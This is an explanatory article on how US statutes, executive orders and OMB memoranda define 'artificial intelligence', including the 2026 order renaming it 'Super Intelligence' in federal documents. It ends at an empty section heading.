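# The legal definition of "artificial intelligence" in US law, and the president's power to rename it in government documents

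## How does a word get a legal meaning in the United States?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as translating a letter or sorting loan applications. It is also a legal term in the United States. Congress has defined it in more than one statute (a law that Congress passes), and each definition governs only the laws that adopt it. In Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 29 September 2026), President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead, while keeping an existing statutory definition. How much this naming order can change depends on how American law gives words their meaning.

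### Three names that sound alike

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from an August 1955 proposal in which the mathematician John McCarthy, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on the subject at Dartmouth College. They described the problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent if a person did the same. This definition requires no particular level of ability, so a program that plays checkers badly belongs to the field as much as one that proves theorems.

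"Superintelligence", written as one lower-case word, does specify a level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it since the late 1990s to mean an intellect far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought, and his 2014 book of that name made it the standard term. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, had described a similar idea, an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

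The word still has roughly that sense. Specialists generally use it for a hypothetical machine that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the president's choice "an existing term of art", meaning an expression with a settled technical sense. The naming order gave that expression a third, official use. In federal documents, Super Intelligence (SI) now means everything covered by the retained statutory definition of AI, including both weak and powerful systems.

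### Which official texts outrank which

The Constitution ranks above every other American legal text. Below it, five kinds of document matter for the wording of AI policy, and a lower one generally cannot contradict a higher one.

| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its scope, agencies and president included | Congress passes another statute |
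| Regulation | An agency, under power that a statute gives it | The public and the agency itself | The agency makes a new rule, or Congress steps in |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies and employees directly, others indirectly | This president or a later one amends or revokes it; Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on power it delegated |
| Guidance | An agency | Generally nobody, though companies often follow it | The agency rewrites or withdraws it |
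| Government contract | An agency and a supplier | Those two parties | Both agree, or the agency uses a right to make changes that the contract gives it |

Congress passes statutes as separate acts, which are then arranged by subject in the numbered titles of the US Code, so "15 U.S.C. 9401" means section 9401 of title 15. The difference between an act and the Code occasionally matters, because Congress has enacted only some of the titles themselves as law. The office of the U.S. House of Representatives that prepares the Code counts 27 such titles, and their wording is "legal evidence" of the law. As the office explains in *Positive Law Codification*, the wording of the other titles is only prima facie evidence, which a court accepts until somebody shows that the underlying act reads differently.

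Title 15, which contains the definition of AI that the naming order keeps (the Title 15 definition), is one of the prima facie titles. The authoritative text of that definition is therefore in the act it comes from, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed that act as part of a large defense bill, over President Trump's veto, on 1 January 2021.

An agency that wants to change a word in a binding regulation usually has to publish a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and let the public comment. It must generally publish the final text at least 30 days before that text takes effect, according to *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs this process, defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending,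 or repealing a rule". A new administration therefore has to go through the process again to change or repeal even part of a final rule, according to the Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* The Act contains some exceptions to these requirements.

The place of executive orders in the ranking is less settled. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of one, though presidents have issued them since George Washington. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. John F. Kennedy set out the customary drafting procedure in a 1962 order. The White House budget office collects comments from the agencies concerned, Justice Department lawyers check the draft's form and legality, and the *Federal Register*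 office looks for clerical errors. Presidents face no penalty for skipping these steps, and have done so for some important orders.

Executive orders govern federal employees directly and private citizens only indirectly, according to Good Authority's *Executive orders and their cousins*, though the indirect effects can be large. A president's successor can undo an order with just a signature.

A president can occasionally amend a regulation by executive order. In July 2018, President Trump changed how the government hires administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside agencies, with an order that directly amended three provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) traces this power to a statute that lets the president personally write rules for the civil service, which presidents from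 Harry Truman to Barack Obama had used in the same way. The Supreme Court had also held, in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), that the Administrative Procedure Act, which binds agencies, does not bind the president. The Congressional Research Service concludes that an agency amending its own rules to comply with an order will probably still have to give notice and take comments. For most regulations, then, a president can order an agency to begin the amendment process but cannot amend the rule directly.

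Guidance ranges from compliance guides to internal training material. Agencies use it to explain how they interpret the law or plan to use their discretion. Because they can issue it without notice and comment, they can also withdraw it quickly, and a new president can direct them to do so on the first day, as a Congressional Research Service passage in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* points out.

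Courts decide for themselves whether an agency document is mere guidance. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. The first instructed agency staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to review it because state authorities could ignore it and the agency could not enforce it. The same court did review the second, which included standard language saying it was not binding but required state authorities to repair gaps in air-pollution monitoring through the permits that companies needed. What a document made people do counted for more than how the agency described it, a distinction that also matters when the government changes a label.

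Unlike these sources, a contract gets its force from the parties' agreement. If a supplier signs a contract that defines AI by pointing to a statute, the supplier must perform on those terms even if the statute would not otherwise apply to the supplier. A change in the government's vocabulary does not by itself alter a contract that both sides have already signed.

### What a definition section does

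Many American statutes have a definitions section, and its opening words set where the definitions apply. The Title 15 definition of "artificial intelligence" is in a list that begins "In this chapter" (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*). Congress wrote "this division", meaning one division of the 2021 defense act, and according to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, "chapter" replaced it when the division moved into the Code. Under either wording, the definition applies only to that legislation. A court interpreting "artificial intelligence" in an unrelated tax or labor statute may consult the definition but doesn't have to apply it.

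Congress can extend a definition to another law by citing it. In the research provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (*42 U.S.C. § 18901*), the term "artificial intelligence" "has the meaning given such term in section 9401 of title 15". This saves space and makes the two definitions match, at least on the day of enactment. If Congress later amends the original, the borrowed definition may not change. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described a traditional rule of thumb that a statute citing another by section number in effect copies the cited text as it stood at the time, without later amendments, while a reference to a general body of law changes as that law changes. Context can overcome this presumption, but a drafter who wanted to change a borrowed definition everywhere would be unwise to amend only the original.

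If a definition uses the verb "means", courts ordinarily treat the stated meaning as complete, while "includes" usually allows for things the definition doesn't list. The Title 15 definition uses "means".

An explicit legal definition overrides everyday usage within its scope, even when the result sounds odd. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Nebraska ban on what the legislature called "partial birth abortion". The state's attorney general argued that the phrase ordinarily referred to one particular procedure, which doctors used less often, and that the ban therefore covered nothing else. But the legislature's written definition also covered the most common procedure for abortions at that stage of pregnancy. The majority held that courts must follow an explicit definition "even if it varies from that term's ordinary meaning", and declined to give the attorney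 general's narrower reading controlling weight. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but the rule about definitions does not depend on that right.

A unanimous Court applied the same rule in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Somers had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but to nobody outside his company. He then claimed the protection that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gives to a "whistleblower". Most people would call him one, but the Act defines the word as a person who gives information about violations "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) stresses that the definition mattered because the Act, unlike an older law, offers double back pay and a direct route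 to federal court.

In 2011 the Commission issued a rule extending the term "whistleblower" to people who reported internally. A federal appeals court accepted that reading, but the Supreme Court reversed it, according to Perkins Coie's *U.S. Supreme Court Refuses to Expand Definition of “Whistleblower”*. A formal regulation could not broaden a word that Congress had defined. Agencies have even less room to interpret statutes since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous.

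Courts sometimes depart from a statutory definition. In *Digital Realty* the justices acknowledged earlier cases in which they had not let a definition control, and distinguished them because following the definition there would have clashed with the scheme Congress had set up. *Bond v. United States* (2014) went further by considering the ordinary meaning of the defined term itself. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the federal chemical weapons statute, whose definition, read literally, covered what she did. The Court refused to read it that way, mainly to leave ordinary local crime to the states, but also because no ordinary speaker would describe her conduct as using a chemical weapon. A judge may therefore consider a term's ordinary meaning when the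 statutory definition is far from it, although *Bond* was an unusual case and *Stenberg* and *Digital Realty* state the normal practice.

### When nobody has defined the word

When Congress leaves a word undefined, courts normally give it its "ordinary or natural meaning". The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used that phrase in a recent decision, *United States v. Neeraj Chopra*, quoting a 1993 Supreme Court case. The classic example is a much older case about tomatoes.

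In the spring of 1886, the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies through New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on vegetables but let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged the duty, and the family paid under protest and sued to get the money back. At the trial, their lawyer read dictionary entries for "fruit" and "vegetables" aloud and called two men with 30 years in the produce business, who testified that the words had no special meaning in the trade.

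The testimony that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special trade meaning probably hurt the side that called the witnesses. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that without such a meaning the words had to take their ordinary one, which judges could know for themselves, using dictionaries only as aids to memory and understanding. Justice Horace Gray conceded that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers and beans. But sellers and diners call them vegetables, and people eat them with the main part of dinner and "not, like fruits generally, as dessert", so the Court upheld the duty on tomatoes.

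Courts still follow some form of the sequence in *Nix*. They first ask whether the word has a specialised meaning in the relevant field, and if it has none, they ask what it means in common speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* describes the same choice in modern terms, as one between words Congress used as terms of art and words it used in their dictionary sense.

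Both halves of the inquiry take more judgment than the tomato case suggests. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the justices split five to four over whether a man "carries a firearm" when the gun is locked in the glove box of his car. A mandatory five-year sentence depended on the answer. The majority relied on dictionaries to find that the ordinary sense of the word covered carrying in a car. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, uses the case to criticise that method. Mouritsen goes further in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, arguing that American courts have no shared, coherent idea of what ordinary meaning is.

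A judge would have trouble interpreting "artificial intelligence" if a law left it undefined, because specialists disagree about where the field ends. An undefined "super intelligence" would be harder to interpret, because the specialist sense excludes nearly everything the naming order calls by that name, and ordinary speakers have had only since September 2026 to get used to the official sense.

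## Does federal law define "artificial intelligence"?

Yes. Congress has defined it more than once, but no single definition applies to all of federal law. The Dictionary Act, at the front of the US Code, defines words such as "person", "vessel" and "vehicle" for every federal statute unless the context indicates otherwise, but it doesn't define "artificial intelligence".

The older of the two main definitions (the 2019 defense definition) comes from section 238 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The newer one, the Title 15 definition, became law on 1 January 2021. Several later statutes adopt one of them by citing it, and a few use the term without defining it.

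### The Title 15 definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is the third entry in the list that opens chapter 119 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Congress has not changed it since the original act. The history note to the Code's *Definitions* section lists only that act, in an edition current through Public Law 119-102, a 2026 statute. The definition has two sentences, and people who quote it often leave out the second.

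The first sentence describes "a machine-based system that can" do certain things. Programs, robots and networks of servers are all machine-based, and the phrase favours no particular technique. Custis, Walker and colleagues count that neutrality as a strength in *Lineage Entries*, a set of essays from the policy group Aspen Digital on where official AI definitions come from, because the law can stay the same when engineers change their methods. The word "can" means the test is what a system is able to do, so a system remains AI while it is switched off or doing something trivial.

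The system must have this ability "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so a person has to supply the aim but not the method. The outputs are "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and any one of the three is enough. The final requirement, "influencing real or virtual environments", is easy to meet because a warehouse, an inbox and a video game all qualify as environments. Grammatically, this phrase could apply to all three outputs or only to decisions. If it applies only to decisions, a prediction that changed nothing would still count.

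The second sentence describes how AI systems work. They take "machine and human-based inputs" and use them for three operations:

- They "perceive real and virtual environments", which covers reading a sensor and, presumably, reading a file or a typed question.
- They "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". A model here is a simplified representation, such as a record of which words tend to turn up in junk mail, and the machine has to do the abstracting.
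- They "use model inference to formulate options for information or action", which means applying the model to a new case to produce an answer or a possible next step.

The word "and" joins the three functions, so a system that performs only two of them doesn't qualify. This is true even if the sentence merely describes AI systems, as the use of "means" only in the first sentence might suggest. If AI systems build models from what they perceive, then a device that builds none is not an AI system. Courts also try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

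A literal reading of the other uses of "and" would exclude many AI systems. Few systems perceive both real and virtual environments, and a self-driving car may run for miles on sensor data with no human input. A court would probably read these phrases as covering either kind of environment or input, and the history of the wording supports that reading.

### What Congress took from the OECD

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on AI that the United States supported. Congress copied the first sentence of the Title 15 definition almost word for word from the recommendation's definition of an "AI system". It left out the OECD's statement that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

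The second sentence of the Title 15 definition comes from a longer description that the OECD's expert group on AI wrote at about the same time. The experts wrote "and/or" where Congress wrote "and". They also included both models that people build by hand and models that a machine derives automatically, but Congress kept only the automatic kind. That omission matters because a lot of older AI consists of rules that people wrote by hand.

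Walker, who contributed the essay on the 2020 act to Custis and colleagues, describes its definition of "artificial intelligence" as Congress's attempt to reconcile diverging definitions in a unified federal standard. President Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, had not helped, since it defined the term as the full extent of federal investments in AI. If a unified standard was the aim, the drafting fell short, because the opening words of the list confine the 2020 definition to its own chapter.

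The OECD rewrote its definition in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the US text stayed as it was.

| | OECD 2019 and Title 15 | OECD since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | makes its outputs | "infers" from its input how to generate them |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" |
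| Environments | real or virtual | physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | varying levels in the OECD text; nothing in Title 15 | varying levels, and varying "adaptiveness after deployment" |

Walker wants Congress to follow the OECD's revision, mainly because the US definition doesn't mention generated content or systems that keep changing after release. His fellow contributor Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, thinks the revision made the OECD's definition worse. She finds "implicit objectives" obscure and dislikes that the definition no longer mentions the people who set a system's goals. She also objects to "infers", which suggests a mind in everyday English and doesn't fit programs that follow fixed rules.

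The OECD answers the first point in its explanatory memorandum with the example of a language model that developers reward in training for plausible replies. The model then has an aim that nobody wrote down as an instruction, which exposes a gap in the older wording. Still, Mitchell's objections suggest that copying the 2023 text would replace some of the present doubts with new ones.

### The 2019 defense definition and its five parts

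In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service (2018) found no official government definition of AI, only two bills from December 2017 that proposed one. Under the bills, the more human-like a system was at its tasks, the more it could be said to use AI. Congress left out that idea but put much of the bills' other wording into section 238 of the defense authorization act that summer.

Section 238 tells the secretary of defense to organise the military's work on AI. Its subsection (g) provides that, "in this section", the term AI "includes the following":

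1. A system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that can learn from experience and improve when it is given data.
2. A system, in software, hardware or any other form, built to solve tasks "requiring human-like" abilities, which may be mental (perceiving, thinking, planning, learning), communicative or physical.
3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the organisation of the mind) as examples.
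4. A set of techniques, machine learning among them, "designed to approximate a cognitive task".
5. A system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

A system needs to match only one part, and because the verb is "includes", a system that matches none of them may still meet the definition. The first two parts depend on what a system does, while the third and fifth depend on what its designers were trying to build. Part 4 covers techniques, so as worded, a method can be AI before anybody has made a product with it.

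Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, traces the fifth part of the definition to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which presents AI as the study of rational agents. He thinks the definition's breadth suited the law's purpose. The Pentagon needed a common vocabulary for a large bureaucracy and a category for tracking and justifying spending, and including some marginal projects does little harm when an official is coordinating AI work. Dalton worries about "AI washing", in which an office or contractor labels ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. He adds that the definition causes trouble when lawmakers reuse it in rules that need a more precise one.

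Subsection (f) gave the secretary of defense a year, until 13 August 2019, to write a definition for the department's use, separate from the list in subsection (g). In November 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* still reported that no official US government definition existed, and treated subsection (g) as a definition for section 238 only.

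The text is hard to find because section 238 appears in the U.S. Code only as a note in title 10, and the note has moved. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 cite its old location. Congress has amended section 238 five times, most recently in December 2024, but the five parts of the definition still read as they did in 2018.

### Five systems under both definitions

Courts have said little about either text, and Dalton found no significant judicial interpretation of the defense definition. The table therefore shows how the most natural reading of the words applies to five systems: a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room falls below 68°F, a spreadsheet that calculates income tax from formulas somebody typed in, a spam filter trained on sorted mail, a chatbot built on a large language model, and an agent that receives a goal and sets its own subgoals.

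| System | Title 15 definition | 2019 defense definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule thermostat | No, because it builds no model | Arguably, under part 1 |
| Tax spreadsheet | No, for the same reason | Doubtful; part 2 or 4 at a stretch |
| Trained spam filter | Yes | Yes, under part 4 and usually part 1 |
| Chatbot | Very probably, though "content" is not a listed output | Yes, under parts 2, 3 and 4 |
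| Agent with its own subgoals | Yes, if it can work towards a goal that a person gave it | Yes, under part 4 and usually parts 1 and 5 |

An ordinary thermostat fits the first sentence of the Title 15 definition but not the second. A person chooses 68 degrees, the device decides to turn on the furnace, and the room gets warmer, so the first sentence alone would make the thermostat AI. The second sentence excludes it because the manufacturer fixed the rule and the device derives nothing from its readings. That reason wouldn't apply to a thermostat that studied the household's habits and adjusted the schedule.

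Even a simple thermostat arguably meets the defense definition. The weather outside is varied and unpredictable, and nobody supervises the device. Dalton points out that the statute sets no threshold for "significant" oversight. The best counterargument is that a thermostat responds to a single number, so the circumstances it operates under hardly vary. A judge might also follow *Bond* and find that a definition covering a household thermostat is too far from the term's ordinary meaning, though courts seldom do that.

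The spreadsheet doesn't form a model from the figures entered in it. But if its owner adds a trend line that estimates next year's income from the last ten years' figures, the software automatically fits a model to data and uses it to make a prediction, for a purpose that a person chose. The Title 15 definition doesn't require the model to be complicated, so a feature that has been in office software for decades may bring the spreadsheet within it. It is less clear whether the defense definition covers the spreadsheet, even without the trend line. Preparing a tax return takes a person some thought, and Dalton fears that part 4 could reach rule-based systems and basic statistics. But a formula computes the tax exactly, so saying that it "approximates" a cognitive task is a strained reading.

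The spam filter fairly clearly counts as artificial intelligence. People mark messages as junk, and the software derives a model from them that predicts whether a new message is junk. This is machine learning, which the Title 15 list separately defines as "an application of artificial intelligence" and part 4 of the defense definition mentions by name.

Walker concludes that the Title 15 definition can be read to cover generative AI because prediction underlies generation, although an essay or a poem is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word, and its replies often include recommendations in the ordinary sense. The government has also read the definition to cover generative AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, adopted the Title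 15 definition and then defined "generative AI" as a class of AI models.

The phrase "human-defined objectives" is hardest to apply to agents. If a manager tells an agent to arrange an office move, and the agent decides by itself to compare removal firms, draft a contract and reschedule a meeting, the manager has still defined the objective. The text doesn't require a person to define every intermediate goal, so the agent qualifies. Custis and Walker both doubt that the phrase will remain workable as agents set more of their own direction. Harder cases include an agent that takes its instructions from another agent, or one that pursues something its developers never intended. The word "can" may cover these agents, since a system able to work towards a human-defined objective keeps that ability while it is doing something else. That argument is plausible, but no court has endorsed it.

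A system therefore fits the Title 15 definition less well the less a person has to do with its goals, but under part 1 of the defense definition, the absence of human oversight is itself a reason to call it AI.

The definitions also differ on programs with hand-written rules. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching what the user typed against a script. Histories of AI usually include it. Mitchell cites it as a program that doesn't "infer" in the sense of the OECD's 2023 definition, and it seems to fail the Title 15 test as well, since it derived no model from its conversations. But its author built it to act like a human in conversation, which is enough to meet part 3 of the defense definition. Mitchell also thinks the OECD definition wrongly covers traditional weather forecasts, which computers produce from sensor readings and the equations of physics. The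 Title 15 definition may exclude them, because physicists supplied the equations and the machine did not abstract them from data, although a lawyer could argue that the computer's picture of today's atmosphere is a model too.

Part 2 of the defense definition is also hard to apply, because it covers tasks "requiring" human-like thought or action. Chess seemed to require human-like thought until computers won by searching millions of positions a second, which no person does. Read strictly, part 2 would stop covering a task as soon as a machine did it in some other way. It makes more sense to read it as covering tasks that a person would need thought or action to do. But that includes nearly everything an office computer does, which is the over-breadth Dalton criticizes.

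### Which laws borrow which definition

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* counts at least four laws dealing with AI that were passed by the Congress of 2019–2020. Two of them became law five days apart but defined AI differently, and Congress has continued to use both definitions.

| Law | Became law | Definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | 27 December 2020 | 2019 defense definition |
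| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | 1 January 2021 | Its own, now in Title 15 |
| CHIPS and Science Act, research provisions | 9 August 2022 | Title 15 definition |
| AI Training Act | 17 October 2022 | 2019 defense definition |
| Advancing American AI Act | 23 December 2022 | 2019 defense definition |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025 | None |
| 2025 budget law, Energy Department AI program | 4 July 2025 | Title 15 definition |
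| Defense act for fiscal year 2026, limit on nuclear weapons agency's AI spending | 18 December 2025 | None cited in the sentence that sets the limit |

Laws about research and development tend to use the Title 15 definition. The CHIPS and Science Act uses it, and its provisions on AI standards and testing in the U.S. Code also refer to the 2020 initiative. The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, uses the same definition where it gives the Energy Department $150 million for AI models trained on scientific data.

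Laws about how the government itself buys and uses AI tend to use the defense act's definition. The first, the AI in Government Act, set up an AI center at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing and property agency, and called for guidance to agencies. It was signed before the Title 15 definition became law, when the defense definition was the only one in force. The Advancing American AI Act later built on that guidance, so defining AI differently would have been awkward. Both acts now appear as notes under the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section, which deals with the White House budget office. Walker calls the later act's use of the defense definition incorrect. "Outdated" would be fairer, since Congress has never repealed that definition and may use the one in any statute it chooses.

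As a result, a definition written for the Pentagon is used mostly outside it. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), which requires annual AI training for the staff who manage and buy things for federal agencies, uses the definition but excludes the Department of Defense. So does the Advancing American AI Act, which orders agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. A recent Senate bill on autonomous weapons cites the Title 15 definition instead.

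The Advancing American AI Act also shows how Congress can define AI broadly and still limit the definition's effects. It separately defines an "artificial intelligence system", a term that excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". A word processor's grammar checker may well be AI under the act, but the word processor is not an AI system, so a duty that applies to systems does not cover it, though a duty that applies to AI might. Some of these duties are also temporary. The act's provisions on contracts and pilot projects lapse on 23 December 2027, and the AI Training Act expires in October 2032.

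Congress evidently knew that it was keeping two definitions, because the defense act that added the Title 15 definition on 1 January 2021 also amended section 238 without changing its five-part definition. A Senate bill in the previous Congress, which didn't become law, would have combined the two by giving AI its Title 15 meaning and adding everything in the five parts. That would have settled which definition to use, but it would also have adopted the defense definition's breadth and uncertainties.

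Presidents have mostly preferred the definition in Title 15. Walker counts six executive orders by Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 that adopted it, and the September 2026 naming order keeps it. An executive order can't change a statute that borrowed the other definition.

### Laws that leave the term undefined

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, covers fakes as well as real photographs. It describes fakes as images created with software, machine learning, artificial intelligence or "any other computer-generated or technological means". The act doesn't define AI, and it doesn't need to, because a prosecutor has to show that someone made the image with technology but not which kind.

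The 2025 budget law defines AI for the Energy Department's program, but it also gives the military money for AI, including $250 million for Cyber Command's AI work, in provisions that cite no definition. The missing definition matters mainly to the officials who decide which projects the money can pay for, and they can get some guidance from the context.

A missing definition can matter more when the term sets the limits of a prohibition. One section of the December 2025 defense act appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. It allows the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, to spend its money on "artificial intelligence technologies" only to support its nuclear security missions. The sentence cites neither the Title 15 definition nor the defense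 definition. Unless another provision of the same statute supplies a meaning, a laboratory that wanted to use those funds for an unrelated physics simulation would have to work out whether the simulation was AI in the ordinary sense. The Title 15 definition would probably exclude a simulation whose equations people wrote by hand, and the defense definition might well include it.

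## How do federal agencies decide what counts as AI?

Most agencies use the definition of AI set out by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency management. On 3 April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 adopts the 2019 defense definition, which the laws it implements also use. The naming order keeps the Title 15 definition instead. It leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Agencies therefore still identify their AI by the 2019 definition, while the official name SI follows the Title 15 definition.

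### How OMB reads the defense definition

The mismatch matters less in practice than the two statutes suggest, because OMB also gave agencies instructions for reading the definition:

- AI includes machine learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), transfer learning (adapting a model from one task to another) and generative AI, and it may include other techniques.
- AI does not include "robotic process automation", or any other system that follows only human-written rules or learns solely by repeating a practice exactly as it observed it.
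- No system is too simple to be AI. It makes no difference if a model has few parameters (the adjustable values inside it) or learned from little data.
- A system can be AI with or without autonomy, and with or without a person overseeing it.

The exclusion of rule-based systems narrows the definition most. It removes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a clerk's steps, such as opening each emailed form, copying the applicant's name and typing it into a database. It also removes the thermostat, the tax spreadsheet and ELIZA, all of which the five-part definition covers or arguably covers. The word "only" limits the exclusion to systems that run entirely on human-written rules. If a benefits office applies hand-written eligibility rules but adds a trained model that flags odd claims, the model is still AI.

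Under the instruction about simplicity, even a spreadsheet's trend line counts as AI, though it has only two parameters (a slope and a starting value). An agency that applied the instruction literally would have a very long list to report.

Whether OMB may narrow the definition in this way is debatable. The statute uses the word "includes", and its fifth part covers software that achieves goals by planning and reasoning, which engineers can build entirely from hand-written rules. OMB limited its instructions to the purposes of the memorandum, and a court interpreting the underlying laws would not have to follow them. But the duties fall on agencies, which have little reason to sue over them.

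M-25-21 kept the definition of AI from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB had invited comments on a draft of the 2024 memorandum and published its replies to the 208 submissions it received (OMB, 2024). Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes the resemblance between the Biden and Trump texts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB's December 2025 memorandum on buying large language models, treats M-25-21 as still in force.

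Parts 2 and 3 of the defense definition refer to human likeness, but OMB's instructions do not. This brings OMB closer to how AI researchers were already describing AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed researchers and reviewed published policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. Researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers compared machines with human thought and behaviour. Krafft and her colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness suited hypothetical machines better than software already in use, and that regulators would therefore neglect that software. Their evidence is dated, since it precedes both the Title 15 definition and ChatGPT. Chatbots have also weakened part of the argument, because a definition based on human likeness now fits some of the most widely used software.

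### Where the count and the name diverge

Under OMB's instructions, the two tests give the same result for most ordinary software but differ, or may differ, in borderline cases. The table gives the most natural reading of each test.

| System | AI under OMB's test | SI under the naming order (Title 15 definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Script that copies forms into a database | No, OMB excludes it by name | No, it builds no model |
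| Trend line fitted to past figures | Yes, however simple | Yes, read literally |
| Image generator | Yes, as generative AI | Probably, though "content" is not a listed output |
| Truck scheduler that searches routes using costs typed in by engineers | Unclear | Probably not |
| Agent that can pursue only aims nobody gave it | Yes, if it learned from data | Doubtful |

The truck scheduler is hard to classify because engineers wrote every rule it follows but could not have predicted the route it picks. An official could reasonably decide that people defined its behaviour, or that they defined only its method for choosing a route. Under Title 15, the more natural objection to calling the scheduler AI is that it does not abstract a model from anything it perceives.

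An agency can now face both definitions at once. In *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, told grant applicants that it interprets "SI" by the Title 15 wording. NIH's parent department still has to use the defense definition when it reports the tools it uses.

### One word processor, two answers

One of OMB's two memoranda covers AI in general. The other, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers "AI systems" as the Advancing American AI Act defines them. That act excludes common commercial products. Under M-25-22, the buying rules therefore do not apply to a product if the general public can readily get it, rather than it being specialised for government, and it has substantial uses apart from AI. Ordinary word-processing software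 that suggests text and corrects spelling is exempt, while a word processor that people use mainly for its AI is probably covered.

Agencies must still report using the kinds of AI product that the buying rules leave out, such as AI tools in word processors and AI-driven map applications. Each year they compile an inventory of their "AI use cases", and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) repeats the defense definition for that purpose. OMB decided that listing every use of off-the-shelf AI separately was impractical, but that the law did not allow agencies to omit such uses. It therefore named 20 common uses, including these two, sorting email, drafting documents and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency may report each of them once, however many offices do it.

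An agency's inventory total can differ from the number of AI tools it uses. Each entry is a use case, or scenario, so one chatbot licence can produce several entries. Agencies also list tools they are still developing or testing, and those they retired in the past year. They leave out AI in national security systems and most AI used for basic or applied research, and neither the Defense Department nor the intelligence agencies file an inventory under this guidance. If officials aren't sure whether something belongs, OMB tells them to "err on the side of inclusion". Agencies may withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

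### When the label brings duties

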